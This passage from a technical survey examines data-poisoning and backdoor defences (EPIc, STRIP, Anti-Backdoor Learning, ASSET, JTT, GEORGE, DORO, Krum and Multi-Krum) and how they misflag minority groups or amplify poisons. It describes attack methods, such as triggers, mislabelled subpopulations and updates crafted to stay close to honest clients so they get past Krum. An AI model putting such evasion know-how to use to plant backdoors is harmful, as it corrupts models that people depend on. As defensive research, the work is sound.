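| 95% | 0.3 | 27.6 | 0.6 | 21.4 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| 85% | 0.6 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

Much of the apparent rapid drop in bias as the rare groups grow is arithmetic. Weighted by group size, the rates imply that the filter removed about 1.7% of the even digits and 1.6% of the odd ones in every row. When the rare colour makes up 0.5% of a class, the whole group is smaller than the number of examples removed, and the filter deleted all of it. When it makes up 25%, the filter could have deleted at most about 7% of the group, even if it had removed nothing else.

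The filter's bias towards removing rare digits weakens but doesn't disappear. In the last row, it still removed rare digits at three to five times the rate of common ones. Among the even digits, the rare colour made up a quarter of the class but nearly two thirds of the removals.

The 95% row comes closest to Waterbirds and CelebA, where the rarest group is 5% to 6% of its class. In that row, the privacy filter removed about a quarter of the rare digits, whereas EPIc removed most of the rarest group. The two defences may have deleted very different amounts of data, so we can't conclude that the privacy filter is gentler on minority examples.

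The removals also reduced the model's usefulness more for the rare groups than for the common ones, though the removal rates alone aren't enough to calculate the difference.

### Must such a filter target minorities?

Modi and colleagues argue that the bias is partly a matter of definition. To measure how much a model leaks about an example, they train many models with the example and many without it, then check how well the loss on that example separates the two sets. This gives a lower bound on a quantity ε. If the bound is zero, they have found no leak. Otherwise, ignoring a small correction, some observation is at least $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely in one set as in the other.

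Without the filter, this audit gave an ε of 1.145 (a factor of about 3.1) for an example from a minority group and 0.043 (a factor of about 1.04) for one from a majority group, on the version of ColoredMNIST in which 75% of digits have the usual colour. Any method that lowers the leak has to reduce the model's dependence on examples it memorises, which come disproportionately from the minority.

The audit figures are somewhat uncertain because they rest on statistical shortcuts that can inflate the estimate, as the paper points out. The contrast between the two figures is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

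The argument is convincing for privacy but applies only partly to poisoning. A privacy method has to hide the influence of every record, including honest ones, while a poison filter only has to stop the attacker's examples. Memorising a rare bird does no harm to security. The conflict arises when the filter treats signs of memorisation, such as a high loss or an unusual gradient, as evidence of poisoning. Other evidence, such as where an example came from, could in principle distinguish poisons from rare honest examples.

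### STRIP: screening inputs while the model is in use

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves the training data alone. When a new image arrives, the defender blends it with *N* clean images and runs the model on each blend. An ordinary image should give uncertain predictions, because every blend contains two competing pictures. A strong trigger survives the blending and keeps producing the attacker's label with high confidence. STRIP measures this by the average entropy

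$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{j,c}\,\log_2 p_{j,c}$$

where $p_{j,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class *c* for blend *j*. It rejects the image if *H* falls below a threshold.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested STRIP as well as EPIc, and cite the results among their evidence that defences fail to distinguish poisons from underrepresented groups. STRIP may well work poorly on a task like Waterbirds. About 77% of the training images are landbirds, so if the clean images used for blending have the same mix, most blends of an ordinary landbird contain a second landbird. Both images then support the same answer, so the entropy can be low even without a trigger. Blending also fades the trigger, which may raise the entropy of triggered images. If the entropy ranges of clean and triggered images overlap enough, no threshold will separate them.

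STRIP could be especially likely to reject a clean image of a waterbird in a forest. Most of the clean images blended with it also show land, so a network that relies on the background may confidently classify every blend as a landbird. STRIP would then reject the image because its blends get the same consistent predictions as those of a triggered image. This is an inference from how the method works, and STRIP could instead be less likely to reject such images if the model is unsure about them.

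Wrongly rejecting an image also does a different kind of harm from deleting a training example, because the model gives no answer for that image. An evaluator who computes accuracy only on accepted images won't see this harm, but would see it in each group's rejection rate.

### Looking for examples that are too easy

Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the opposite assumption to EPIc: a network learns a strong trigger faster than it learns what birds or faces look like. Early in training, the method stops the loss on ordinary examples from falling below a set floor, by reversing the gradient whenever it does. Poisons tend to fall below the floor anyway. The defender sets aside the examples with the lowest loss, typically about 1% of the data, and later trains the network to lower its loss on the rest while raising it on those set aside:

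$$\min_\theta \; \big( \bar{L}_{\text{kept}}(\theta) - \bar{L}_{\text{isolated}}(\theta) \big)$$

Few of the examples set aside on Waterbirds should be waterbirds on land, because these are hard to learn. This supports the expectation that such defences spare minorities, but only in the choice of examples. Worst-group accuracy could still change when the second stage alters the network.

A larger concern is that Anti-Backdoor Learning may miss the poisons. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues trained a heavily regularised network on data with 1% backdoor poisons, it misclassified 98.5% of the poisons on Waterbirds and 99.9% on CelebA. These poisons were at least as hard to learn as the minority examples. Anti-Backdoor Learning trains its network differently, but if the poisons were equally hard to learn there, the method would set aside harmless common images and keep nearly all the poisons.

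Some small groups are also easy to learn. For example, a clinic might send in only scans of sick patients, each with the clinic's name printed in the corner. A network could learn the printed name as quickly as it learns a trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning might then set these scans aside and train the network to get them wrong, which would be worse for the clinic's patients than deleting the scans.

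### Comparing with a small trusted set

A third group of defences relies on a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. ASSET, by Pan and colleagues (2023), repeatedly lowers a loss on the trusted set and raises the same loss on the suspect data. The two steps largely cancel out for clean examples in the suspect data. Poisoned examples have no counterpart in the trusted set, so their loss stays high and the defender can detect them.

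Qi and colleagues (2023) use the trusted examples in *confusion training*. They label these examples at random and add them to the training data, which destroys the ordinary link between an image's appearance and its class. The link between a trigger and the attacker's label remains, because no trusted image contains the trigger. The defender then treats an example as suspect if the confused network still predicts its recorded label.

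How these defences affect minorities probably depends on which groups the trusted set includes. If it contains no waterbirds on land, little offsets the rise in their loss under ASSET, which may wrongly flag them as poisons. Confusion training could also wrongly flag them if they have distinctive features and the randomly labelled images don't break the link between those features and the label.

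Such a gap is quite likely with random sampling. If the defender draws 100 trusted images with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set, the chance of drawing no waterbird on land is

$$\left(1 - \frac{56}{4795}\right)^{100} \approx 0.31$$

For blond men in CelebA the chance is about 43%. With 300 images the Waterbirds figure falls to about 3%, but the defender would still expect only three or four birds from that group, which may be too few to represent it well.

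The defender could add minority examples to the trusted set. This takes far less work than labelling the group of every training image, but it protects only groups that the defender knows about and can find clean examples of.

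## Combining a poison filter with extra weight for rare examples

Some training methods raise accuracy on small groups without group labels in the training data. They look for examples that a network gets wrong, or that sit apart in its feature space, and *upweight* them, which means giving them more influence by repeating them or increasing their loss weight. A poison filter looks for much the same examples to delete them. A defender who wants both kinds of protection might use the filter to keep poisons out of the upweighted set.

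### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method of this kind, known as JTT:

1. Train an ordinary network, but stop early or constrain it so strongly that it can't fit every training example.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. This is the error set *E*.
3. Train a second network on all the data, repeating each example in *E* λ times per epoch.

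The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \; + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. The method relies on the first network learning the shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, and therefore misclassifying images where the shortcut predicts the wrong class.

Without an attacker, giving rare examples extra weight works well. Compared with ordinary training, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 on CelebA.

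The error set is a crude selection. On Waterbirds it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 images, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. More than half of the images in it were ordinary waterbirds on water. When Liu and colleagues swapped every image in the set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups seems to matter much more than the particular images.

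JTT still needs some group labels, because the defender has to choose λ and the stopping point by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data. When these settings were chosen for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, worse than with ordinary training. The labelled set can be small, since 119 validation images were enough on Waterbirds.

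### GEORGE

GEORGE, which Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced, looks for groups by clustering. It trains an ordinary network, splits each class into clusters in feature space, and then trains a second network to minimise the average loss of whichever cluster is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{c} \; \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

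Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in cluster *c*. The formula averages the loss within each cluster, so one example in a cluster of 50 counts twenty times as much toward its cluster's loss as one example in a cluster of 1,000 counts toward its own.

Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Small clusters are often the rare groups that the network classifies poorly, so they designed their procedure, GEORGE, to search for them. On clean data, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. With features from a large pre-trained network instead of the first network's own, the CelebA figure rose to 87.3%. GEORGE needs no group labels even for validation, where it uses worst-cluster accuracy in place of worst-group accuracy.

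GEORGE therefore gives extra influence to the kind of small cluster that activation clustering may flag as poisoned.

### Both methods select the poisons too

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran JTT and GEORGE on poisoned versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, using the same three attacks as in their tests of EPIc. They recorded the percentage of each group that each method selected for extra weight, counting the images in the smallest cluster as selected for GEORGE.

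| Method, data and attack | Poisons | Rarest group | Landbirds on water | Common groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5 | 94.6 | 36.9 | 5.0 |
| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 98.2 | 94.6 | 38.7 | 4.8 |
| JTT, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 100.0 | 96.2 | 35.3 | 5.4 |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9 | 96.7 | – | 9.8 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5 | 93.4 | – | 12.5 |

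As intended, both methods select nearly all of the rarest group and few common images, but in every row they select an even larger share of the poisons.

For JTT the reason is simple. The backdoor poisons on Waterbirds are mislabelled landbirds, which the first network classifies as landbirds, so JTT counts them as errors and repeats them. In the backdoor experiments on Waterbirds, JTT repeated each selected image 100 times. The selection rates and group sizes give a rough idea of how this changes each group's influence:

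| Group | Images | Selected | Share of training weight before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 48 | 47 | 1.0% | 10.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 53 | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 3.8% | 15.7% |
| Common groups | 4,555 | 228 | 94.1% | 61.6% |

The waterbirds on land have their share of the weight rise tenfold, as intended, but the poisons' share rises slightly more. On CelebA, where the upweighting factor was 50, a similar calculation raises the poisons' share from 1.0% to about 7.5%.

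### How much this helps the attacker

To measure how the extra weight affects the attack, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared the normal methods with versions in which they manually excluded the poisons from the extra weighting but left them in the training data. The figures are percentages, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method, data and attack | Attack success: normal | Attack success: poisons excluded | Worst group: normal | Worst group: poisons excluded |
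|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 20.4 ± 5.9 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 78.0 ± 4.1 | 81.4 ± 0.9 |
| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 31.4 ± 6.0 | 0.8 ± 1.3 | 61.6 ± 6.8 | 82.3 ± 1.5 |
| JTT, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 13.3 ± 11.5 | 76.1 ± 3.2 | 75.9 ± 0.8 |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.0 | 79.3 ± 0.2 | 79.2 ± 1.1 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 15.8 ± 3.9 | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 77.3 ± 2.5 | 79.3 ± 2.1 |

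The CelebA row is the most worrying because a defender who checked both worst-group and overall accuracy would see nothing wrong. With normal JTT, the backdoor works almost every time, but worst-group accuracy is the same as when the poisons get no extra weight, and overall accuracy is only one point lower (82.6% against 83.6%).

The subpopulation attack lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 61.6%, which removes the benefit of using JTT. The gradient matching result is weak evidence, since the difference is one extra success in fifteen attempts. In a larger test with 100 targets, JTT's extra weight raised the attack success rate from 5.6% to 8.6%.

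The contrast between 97.7% and 0.3% exaggerates how much JTT strengthens the backdoor compared with ordinary training. When the poisons are excluded from the extra weighting, thousands of legitimate images still get 50 times their normal weight, so the poisons' share of the total weight falls to about 0.16%, from the 1.0% they would have under ordinary training. The paper doesn't include an ordinarily trained network for this backdoor, but it does for the subpopulation attack on CelebA. With 1% poisons, that attack succeeded 14.1% of the time under JTT and 0.1% under ordinary training. With 2%, the figures were 46.8% and 0.3%. JTT therefore does strengthen poisoning, but this comparison doesn't show by how much for the backdoor.

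Changing JTT's settings did not remove the problem. On Waterbirds, repeating the selected images 20 times instead of 100 raised the backdoor's success rate to 66.6%, which surprised the researchers and which they did not explain. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised it to 70.6%. Using fewer poisons weakened the attack, which succeeded only 3.5% of the time when poisons made up 0.4% of the data.

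The attacker doesn't need to know much about the groups. When the poisons were drawn from a whole CelebA class without regard to groups, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with either class. It succeeded only 0.1% of the time when the poisons were blond men labelled "not blond". The first network probably gives most blond men that label anyway, in which case JTT would not select most of the poisons.

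Several newer methods find rare examples in other ways, such as looking for images on which several networks disagree. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these methods to select poisons too, because measures of difficulty tend to be correlated, but they did not test this. They did test AFR, another reweighting method, on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. With 1% poisons, the subpopulation attack succeeded 14.4% of the time under AFR and 5.3% under ordinary training.

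### Using EPIc to decide what JTT may upweight

One remedy is to filter the error set. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues first ran EPIc, the filter that looks for isolated gradients, then ran JTT but left the examples EPIc had flagged out of the upweighted set. Flagged examples stayed in the training data with normal weight, so a false alarm should do less harm than it does when EPIc deletes images.

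The experiment combined EPIc with JTT on Waterbirds with 1% backdoor poisons. The later EPIc stops, the more examples it flags. The table gives percentages for three stopping epochs, for JTT without EPIc, and for a perfect detector that flags every poison and nothing else.

| When EPIc stopped | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIc not used | 78.0 ± 4.1 | 20.4 ± 5.9 | 86.7 ± 1.2 |
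| Epoch 3 | 76.5 ± 3.8 | 14.8 ± 4.0 | 91.9 ± 0.3 |
| Epoch 5 | 73.4 ± 7.4 | 6.7 ± 1.7 | 82.8 ± 7.3 |
| Epoch 7 | 42.3 ± 6.6 | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 93.4 ± 0.2 |
| Perfect detector | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 91.0 ± 0.4 |

Only the latest stopping point brought the attack's success rate below 1%, and it lowered worst-group accuracy by 35.7 points compared with JTT alone. This difference is about eight standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation even with three runs. The perfect detector gave slightly better protection and kept worst-group accuracy above 80%. Protection and worst-group accuracy are therefore compatible on this dataset, and the loss occurs because EPIc fails to distinguish poisons from waterbirds on land.

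Overall accuracy is again misleading, because the row with the worst result for the small group has the highest overall accuracy in the table, higher even than the perfect detector's.

The trade-off is also very uneven. Stopping at epoch 5 cut the attack's success rate by two thirds, to 6.7%, and the 4.6-point drop in worst-group accuracy is within the noise. Between epochs 5 and 7, the attack's success rate fell another 5.8 points, while worst-group accuracy fell 31 points. A defender who can tolerate a 6.7% success rate might reasonably stop at epoch 5. That rate could still be far too high for a system that checks faces at a door, for example, since an attacker can try again.

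One explanation for the sudden drop is that JTT needs only some examples from the rare group. The swapping experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that one waterbird on land is about as useful as another. As long as EPIc leaves a fair number of them in the training set, repeating those 100 times may make up for the ones it removes. Once EPIc has flagged nearly all of them, JTT has almost none left to repeat. But the swapping experiment kept the number of images constant, so it doesn't show how few would be enough.

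It is more surprising that worst-group accuracy fell to 42.3%, because the flagged images were still in the training data and various papers report 60% to 73% for ordinary training on Waterbirds. But the flagged images counted only once, while everything in the upweighted set counted 100 times. If EPIc flagged all 56 waterbirds on land and no other legitimate images, their share of the training weight would be about 0.16%, compared with 1.2% without JTT. This could account for much of the loss, and it suggests a simple change that the paper did not test, which is to lower λ as the filter flags more examples. Given the odd result with λ = 20, it is hard to predict whether that would help.

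Upweighting also makes missed poisons more harmful. If the other weights in the Waterbirds experiment stayed the same, a filter would have to catch 44 or 45 of the 48 poisons just to bring their combined share back to the original 1%.

The combination has been tested only once, on one dataset, against one attack and with one filter. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not report results for it on CelebA, where JTT helps the attacker most.

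### DORO: discarding the worst losses, then helping the next worst

A single training objective can also combine the filter and the upweighting. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) starts from *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case among many possible mixes of the training data. When the groups are unknown, a common version of DRO minimises the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the share α of examples with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR, so lowering the CVaR limits the loss of the worst-served group.

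DRO's weakness is that mislabelled and corrupted examples also have high losses. Zhai and colleagues showed this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO gave poor and unstable results until they removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became unstable again, while the results of ordinary training hardly changed.

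DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) discards a share ε of the data before it looks for the worst case. If $P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of the training data, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{P'} \; \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta; P') \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P' + \varepsilon\,\tilde{P}$$

where $P'$ is the part to keep and $\tilde{P}$ the part to discard. For a given model, the best choice is to discard the examples with the highest losses. With the losses sorted from highest to lowest as $\ell_{(1)}, \dots, \ell_{(n)}$, the quantity to minimise is then

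$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=k+1}^{k+m} \ell_{(j)}, \qquad k = \varepsilon n, \quad m = \alpha\,(n-k)$$

when *k* and *m* are whole numbers. DORO makes this selection afresh in every batch of training examples, so an example that it discards in one step can count in the next. EPIc's deletions, by contrast, are permanent.

Ten invented losses illustrate what the two parameters do: 6.0, 3.0, 2.4, 2.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The first belongs to a poisoned example, the next three to a rare group and the rest to common examples.

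| Objective | Discarded | Losses that count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | all ten | 1.50 |
| CVaR, worst three of ten | none | 6.0, 3.0, 2.4 | 3.80 |
| DORO, ε = 10%, α = 1/3 | 6.0 | 3.0, 2.4, 2.1 | 2.50 |
| DORO, ε = 40%, α = 1/3 | 6.0, 3.0, 2.4, 2.1 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35 |

Plain CVaR puts a third of its weight on the poison. DORO with ε = 10% puts all of its weight on the rare group, which is ideal. With ε = 40%, it discards the rare group along with the poison and trains on two common examples that didn't need extra weight.

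Even with the right ε, DORO works only if the poison has a higher loss than the rare examples. Suppose the poison has a loss of 3.0 and a rare example has a loss of 6.0. DORO with ε = 10% then discards the rare example and gives the poison a third of the weight, compared with a tenth in ordinary training.

### DORO on CelebA

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on CelebA with 16 overlapping groups, made by crossing hair colour with eight features such as sex, age and straight hair. They also combined it with a second form of DRO, which uses the chi-squared divergence (χ²) to limit how far the worst case can differ from the training data. The figures are percentages with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

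| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 53.9 ± 2.0 |
| CVaR | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9 ± 0.5 | 72.2 ± 3.1 |
| χ²-DRO | 83.9 ± 1.4 | 67.8 ± 3.2 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 82.2 ± 1.2 | 68.3 ± 1.8 |

For CVaR, discarding the highest losses improved worst-group accuracy by almost six points and average accuracy by ten. For χ²-DRO, the gain was half a point, which is well within the uncertainty. On two other datasets, DORO improved worst-group accuracy over the corresponding form of DRO by between 0.9 and 4.1 points.

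JTT's worst-group accuracy on clean CelebA is 81.1% over four groups, while DORO's is 72.2% over 16, which is a harder test. The 16 include the usual four, so DORO's worst accuracy on those four is at least 72.2%. Liu and colleagues do give a reason to expect CVaR-based methods to do worse than JTT. CVaR keeps changing which examples it upweights, and on Waterbirds it sometimes covered as little as 20% of the rarest group. When they made JTT recompute its error set every 10 epochs, its worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when it updated every 50.

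None of these DORO experiments involved an attacker. The outliers in CelebA were errors already in the dataset, so the results show that DORO copes with natural noise, but not that it stops deliberate poisoning.

### When the discarded fraction is wrong

In theory, DORO only needs an ε at least as large as the true share of outliers. But in the CelebA experiments, with α fixed at 20%, worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased from zero, peaked at 0.5% and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the data are outliers.

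The peak could also reflect the size of the small groups. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA, so an ε of 1% discards more images than the group contains. If blond men have some of the highest losses among legitimate images, a larger ε will start to remove them regardless of the true noise level.

DORO might do well against a backdoor, because the poisons could have higher losses than the rare examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues report that a network trained without poisons has an average loss of 0.07 on CelebA's non-blond men and 1.90 on its blond men. If an attacker labels the non-blond men "blond", their average loss must be at least 2.7, because the network is so confident that they are not blond. This ignores the trigger, which could change the loss somewhat. Many of the poisons would therefore be among the first examples DORO discards, because of the same high losses that make JTT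 repeat them.

Unfortunately, selecting within batches makes even this favourable case difficult. The CelebA experiments used batches of 400. With 1% poisons, a batch contains four on average, but the number varies. Suppose poisons always have the highest losses:

- **With ε = 1%**, DORO discards exactly four images per batch. Some batches contain more than four poisons, and on average about 0.8 poisons per batch get through. They join the worst 20% of the batch, about 79 images, and make up 1% of the weight, the same share as in ordinary training.
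- **With ε = 2%**, DORO discards eight images, and only about 0.03 poisons per batch get through. But it also discards about four legitimate images per batch, while the average batch has only 3.4 blond men.

These figures follow from the batch size and the group sizes, and nobody has checked them in an experiment. They also apply only to the start of training. If enough poisons get through for the network to learn the trigger, the losses on all the poisons will fall and DORO will stop discarding them.

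Zhai and colleagues chose α, ε and the final checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. When they kept α and ε but picked the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy, DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary training under the same rule. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO loss did even worse. They leave model selection without group labels as an open question.

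### Newer versions of the idea

The main theoretical criticism of DORO is that training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the model that minimises the DORO objective, which is the model Zhai and colleagues prove results about. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) make this criticism in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* and give an efficient algorithm that does have a guarantee. If an attacker replaces a share ε of the data with arbitrary examples, the algorithm's error in the objective grows in proportion to √ε.

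The price is a narrower problem. Their result covers linear prediction models with certain convex losses, such as logistic regression, and not deep networks. It also protects against a different kind of change. Li and colleagues consider test data whose features have moved by a limited distance on average, measured by the Wasserstein-1 distance. For their losses, the worst case over all such moves has a simple form:

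$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w; x, y)\big] + \rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w \rVert$$

where *w* holds the model's weights, ρ is the size of the allowed move and ζ is a constant of the loss function. The first term is the ordinary average loss over clean data, and a group with 1% of the examples still gets 1% of the weight. The guarantee may be valuable against poisoning, but it isn't a substitute for JTT or DORO when the concern is a small group.

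*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) stays closer to DORO and extends it to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. The standard Cox model compares each patient who dies with all the patients still under observation at that time. Each patient therefore affects other patients' losses, so a method can't simply sort individual losses and discard the highest.

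Their method alternates between updating the model and updating two sets of example weights. One set reduces the influence of suspected outliers, and the other puts more weight on the hardest remaining examples. When the loss can be computed separately for each example, the CVaR version of DORO is a special case of their objective. In tests on simulated data and two survival benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found that training remained stable with contaminated data and that worst-group performance improved substantially. The user still has to choose ε and α, and the method still treats a high contribution to the loss as a sign of contamination when it sets the first group of weights. It could therefore reduce the influence of patients with a rare form of a disease, as can happen to blond men in CelebA.

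## Krum: honest clients rejected and a targeted group protected

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced Krum, a robust aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. They first proved that no weighted sum of the updates, including federated averaging, can withstand even one Byzantine client.

Choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others is also unsafe. One attacker can send an extreme update that moves the average far from the honest updates, and a second can send that average, which will then be chosen. Krum avoids this by scoring each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbours.

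### How Krum chooses an update

Suppose the server receives updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and assumes that at most *f* of the clients are Byzantine. It gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $V_i$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest for that round. The guarantee requires $2f+2 < n$.

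Clients in a cluster of similar clients all score near zero only if each one's $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours are also in the cluster. Krum requires $2f+2<n$, so $n-f-2$ is greater than $n/2-1$ and the cluster must contain more than half of the clients. In any smaller group, each client's score includes some distances to dissimilar clients outside the group.

The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and that their typical distance from that gradient is small compared with its length. With ten clients, one of them Byzantine, the formula limits this distance to about 21% of the gradient's length. A client with rare data violates the first assumption because even its average update differs from the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues list skewed data among the practical causes of Byzantine failures, alongside stalled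 machines, which would make an honest client with unusual patients one of the faults the rule should tolerate.

Suppose the model has a single parameter. Five clients have common data, one honest client has rare data, and one client is an attacker. With *n* = 7 and *f* = 1, each client's score is the sum of four squared distances.

| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| Common 1 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
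| Common 2 | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| Common 3 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Common 4 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| Common 5 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Rare, honest | 3.0 | 12.30 |
| Attacker | −4.0 | 106.14 |

Krum applies the update of 1.2. It rejects the attacker, but also the honest client with rare data. If the next round's updates are similar to these, Krum will reject the client with rare data again, and this can continue throughout training. Krum also discards the updates from the other four common clients, but this does them little harm because the chosen client has similar data.

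### Multi-Krum keeps more clients

Multi-Krum averages several updates instead of choosing one. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which the server averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores. They report that practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and they give the first proof that it is robust.

Multi-Krum allows *m* to be at most $n-f$, which is six in the example. With *m* set to six, it drops only the attacker and returns an average of 1.5, which includes the rare client's update. But this depends on the attacker being the most unusual participant. If the attacker sends 1.7 instead of −4.0, the rare client has the highest score, and Multi-Krum drops it instead of the attacker.

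Bareilles and colleagues construct a worst case of this kind. With ten clients and *f* = 2, it looks like this:

- Six honest clients send 0.
- Two honest clients send −1.
- Two attackers send a value just below 1.

The attackers are slightly closer to the majority than the two unusual honest clients are, so Multi-Krum with *m* = 8 keeps the attackers. The honest average is −0.25, and Multi-Krum returns almost +0.25. The shared model therefore moves in the wrong direction on the one parameter that the two unusual clients' updates change.

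The robustness proof does not rule out this outcome. It limits the squared error to a multiple of the spread among the honest updates, so the limit rises as honest clients differ more. Here, all of that spread comes from the two unusual clients.

### Ten honest clients with Southwest photographs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed early on that Krum rejects honest clients. In its experiments, an attacker plants a backdoor triggered by a rare but natural kind of input. One version used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". The main dataset, CIFAR-10, includes planes but none of Southwest's. The simulation had 200 clients with heterogeneous data, and the server chose ten for each round.

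Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted how often the server accepted each client's update. Krum never selected the attacker or any of those ten honest clients.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The ten clients made up 5% of the total, so a rule that picked one client at random each round would have only about a 0.6% probability of never picking any of them in 100 rounds.

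Multi-Krum occasionally accepted clients with Southwest images, but only when several honest ones appeared in the same round. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues set *m* to $n-f$, so Multi-Krum drops exactly *f* updates per round and has to keep at least one unusual client if more than *f* appear together. Similar clients also give each other a close neighbour, which lowers their scores. Such rounds are uncommon, since a random draw of ten clients from 200 has about an 8% chance of including two or more from a group of ten.

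The ten clients may also have differed in how much data they had. An even split of the 784 Southwest training images would give each holder about 71, on top of an average of 250 ordinary images. Wang and colleagues found that clients with more data moved further from the shared model in the first round. Some rejections could therefore be due to the size of a client's dataset as well as its content.

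Rejecting honest clients can also make the model easier to attack. In all five tasks Wang and colleagues tried, the backdoor became weaker when honest clients held more of the rare examples with correct labels. They think training by honest clients erases what the attacker taught the model. If Krum excludes those clients, the model loses this protection, and its safety depends on Krum excluding the attacker every time.

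Krum stopped the simplest form of the attack, in which the attacker only changes its training data. But attackers who also kept their updates close to other clients' updates got past every defence tested, including Krum. Krum could even strengthen such an attack, because when it selects the attacker's update, there are no honest updates in that round to dilute the backdoor.

### One honest client with WOW photographs

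In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the harm the exclusion causes. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round. One honest client also received 588 images of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled "airplane". The attacker again used mislabelled Southwest images, for 50 rounds in a row.

They compared accuracy across clients with the *accuracy-parity ratio*, or AP ratio:

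$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{\min_i p_i}{\max_i p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's accuracy on client *i*'s data. It equals 1 if the model serves all clients equally well and 0 if it gets everything wrong for one of them.

Krum kept the backdoor's success low, but the model classified the WOW planes poorly and had a poor AP ratio. Using no defence let the honest client contribute and gave a better AP ratio, but it also let the backdoor work.

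An even split gives each client about 556 ordinary images, so the WOW images make up just over half of the honest client's data. If the model got every WOW image wrong but was equally accurate on every client's ordinary images, the AP ratio would be about 0.49. Even a model that treated every client the same would score below 1, because the ratio compares the best and worst of 90 clients, whose accuracies vary by chance. At 78% accuracy with 556 images per client, its ratio would typically be around 0.89.

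Wang and colleagues say Krum excluded the client because it was too different from the rest. But the client also had about twice as much data as any other, which by itself could have produced a larger update. A control client with 588 extra CIFAR-10 images would have tested this.

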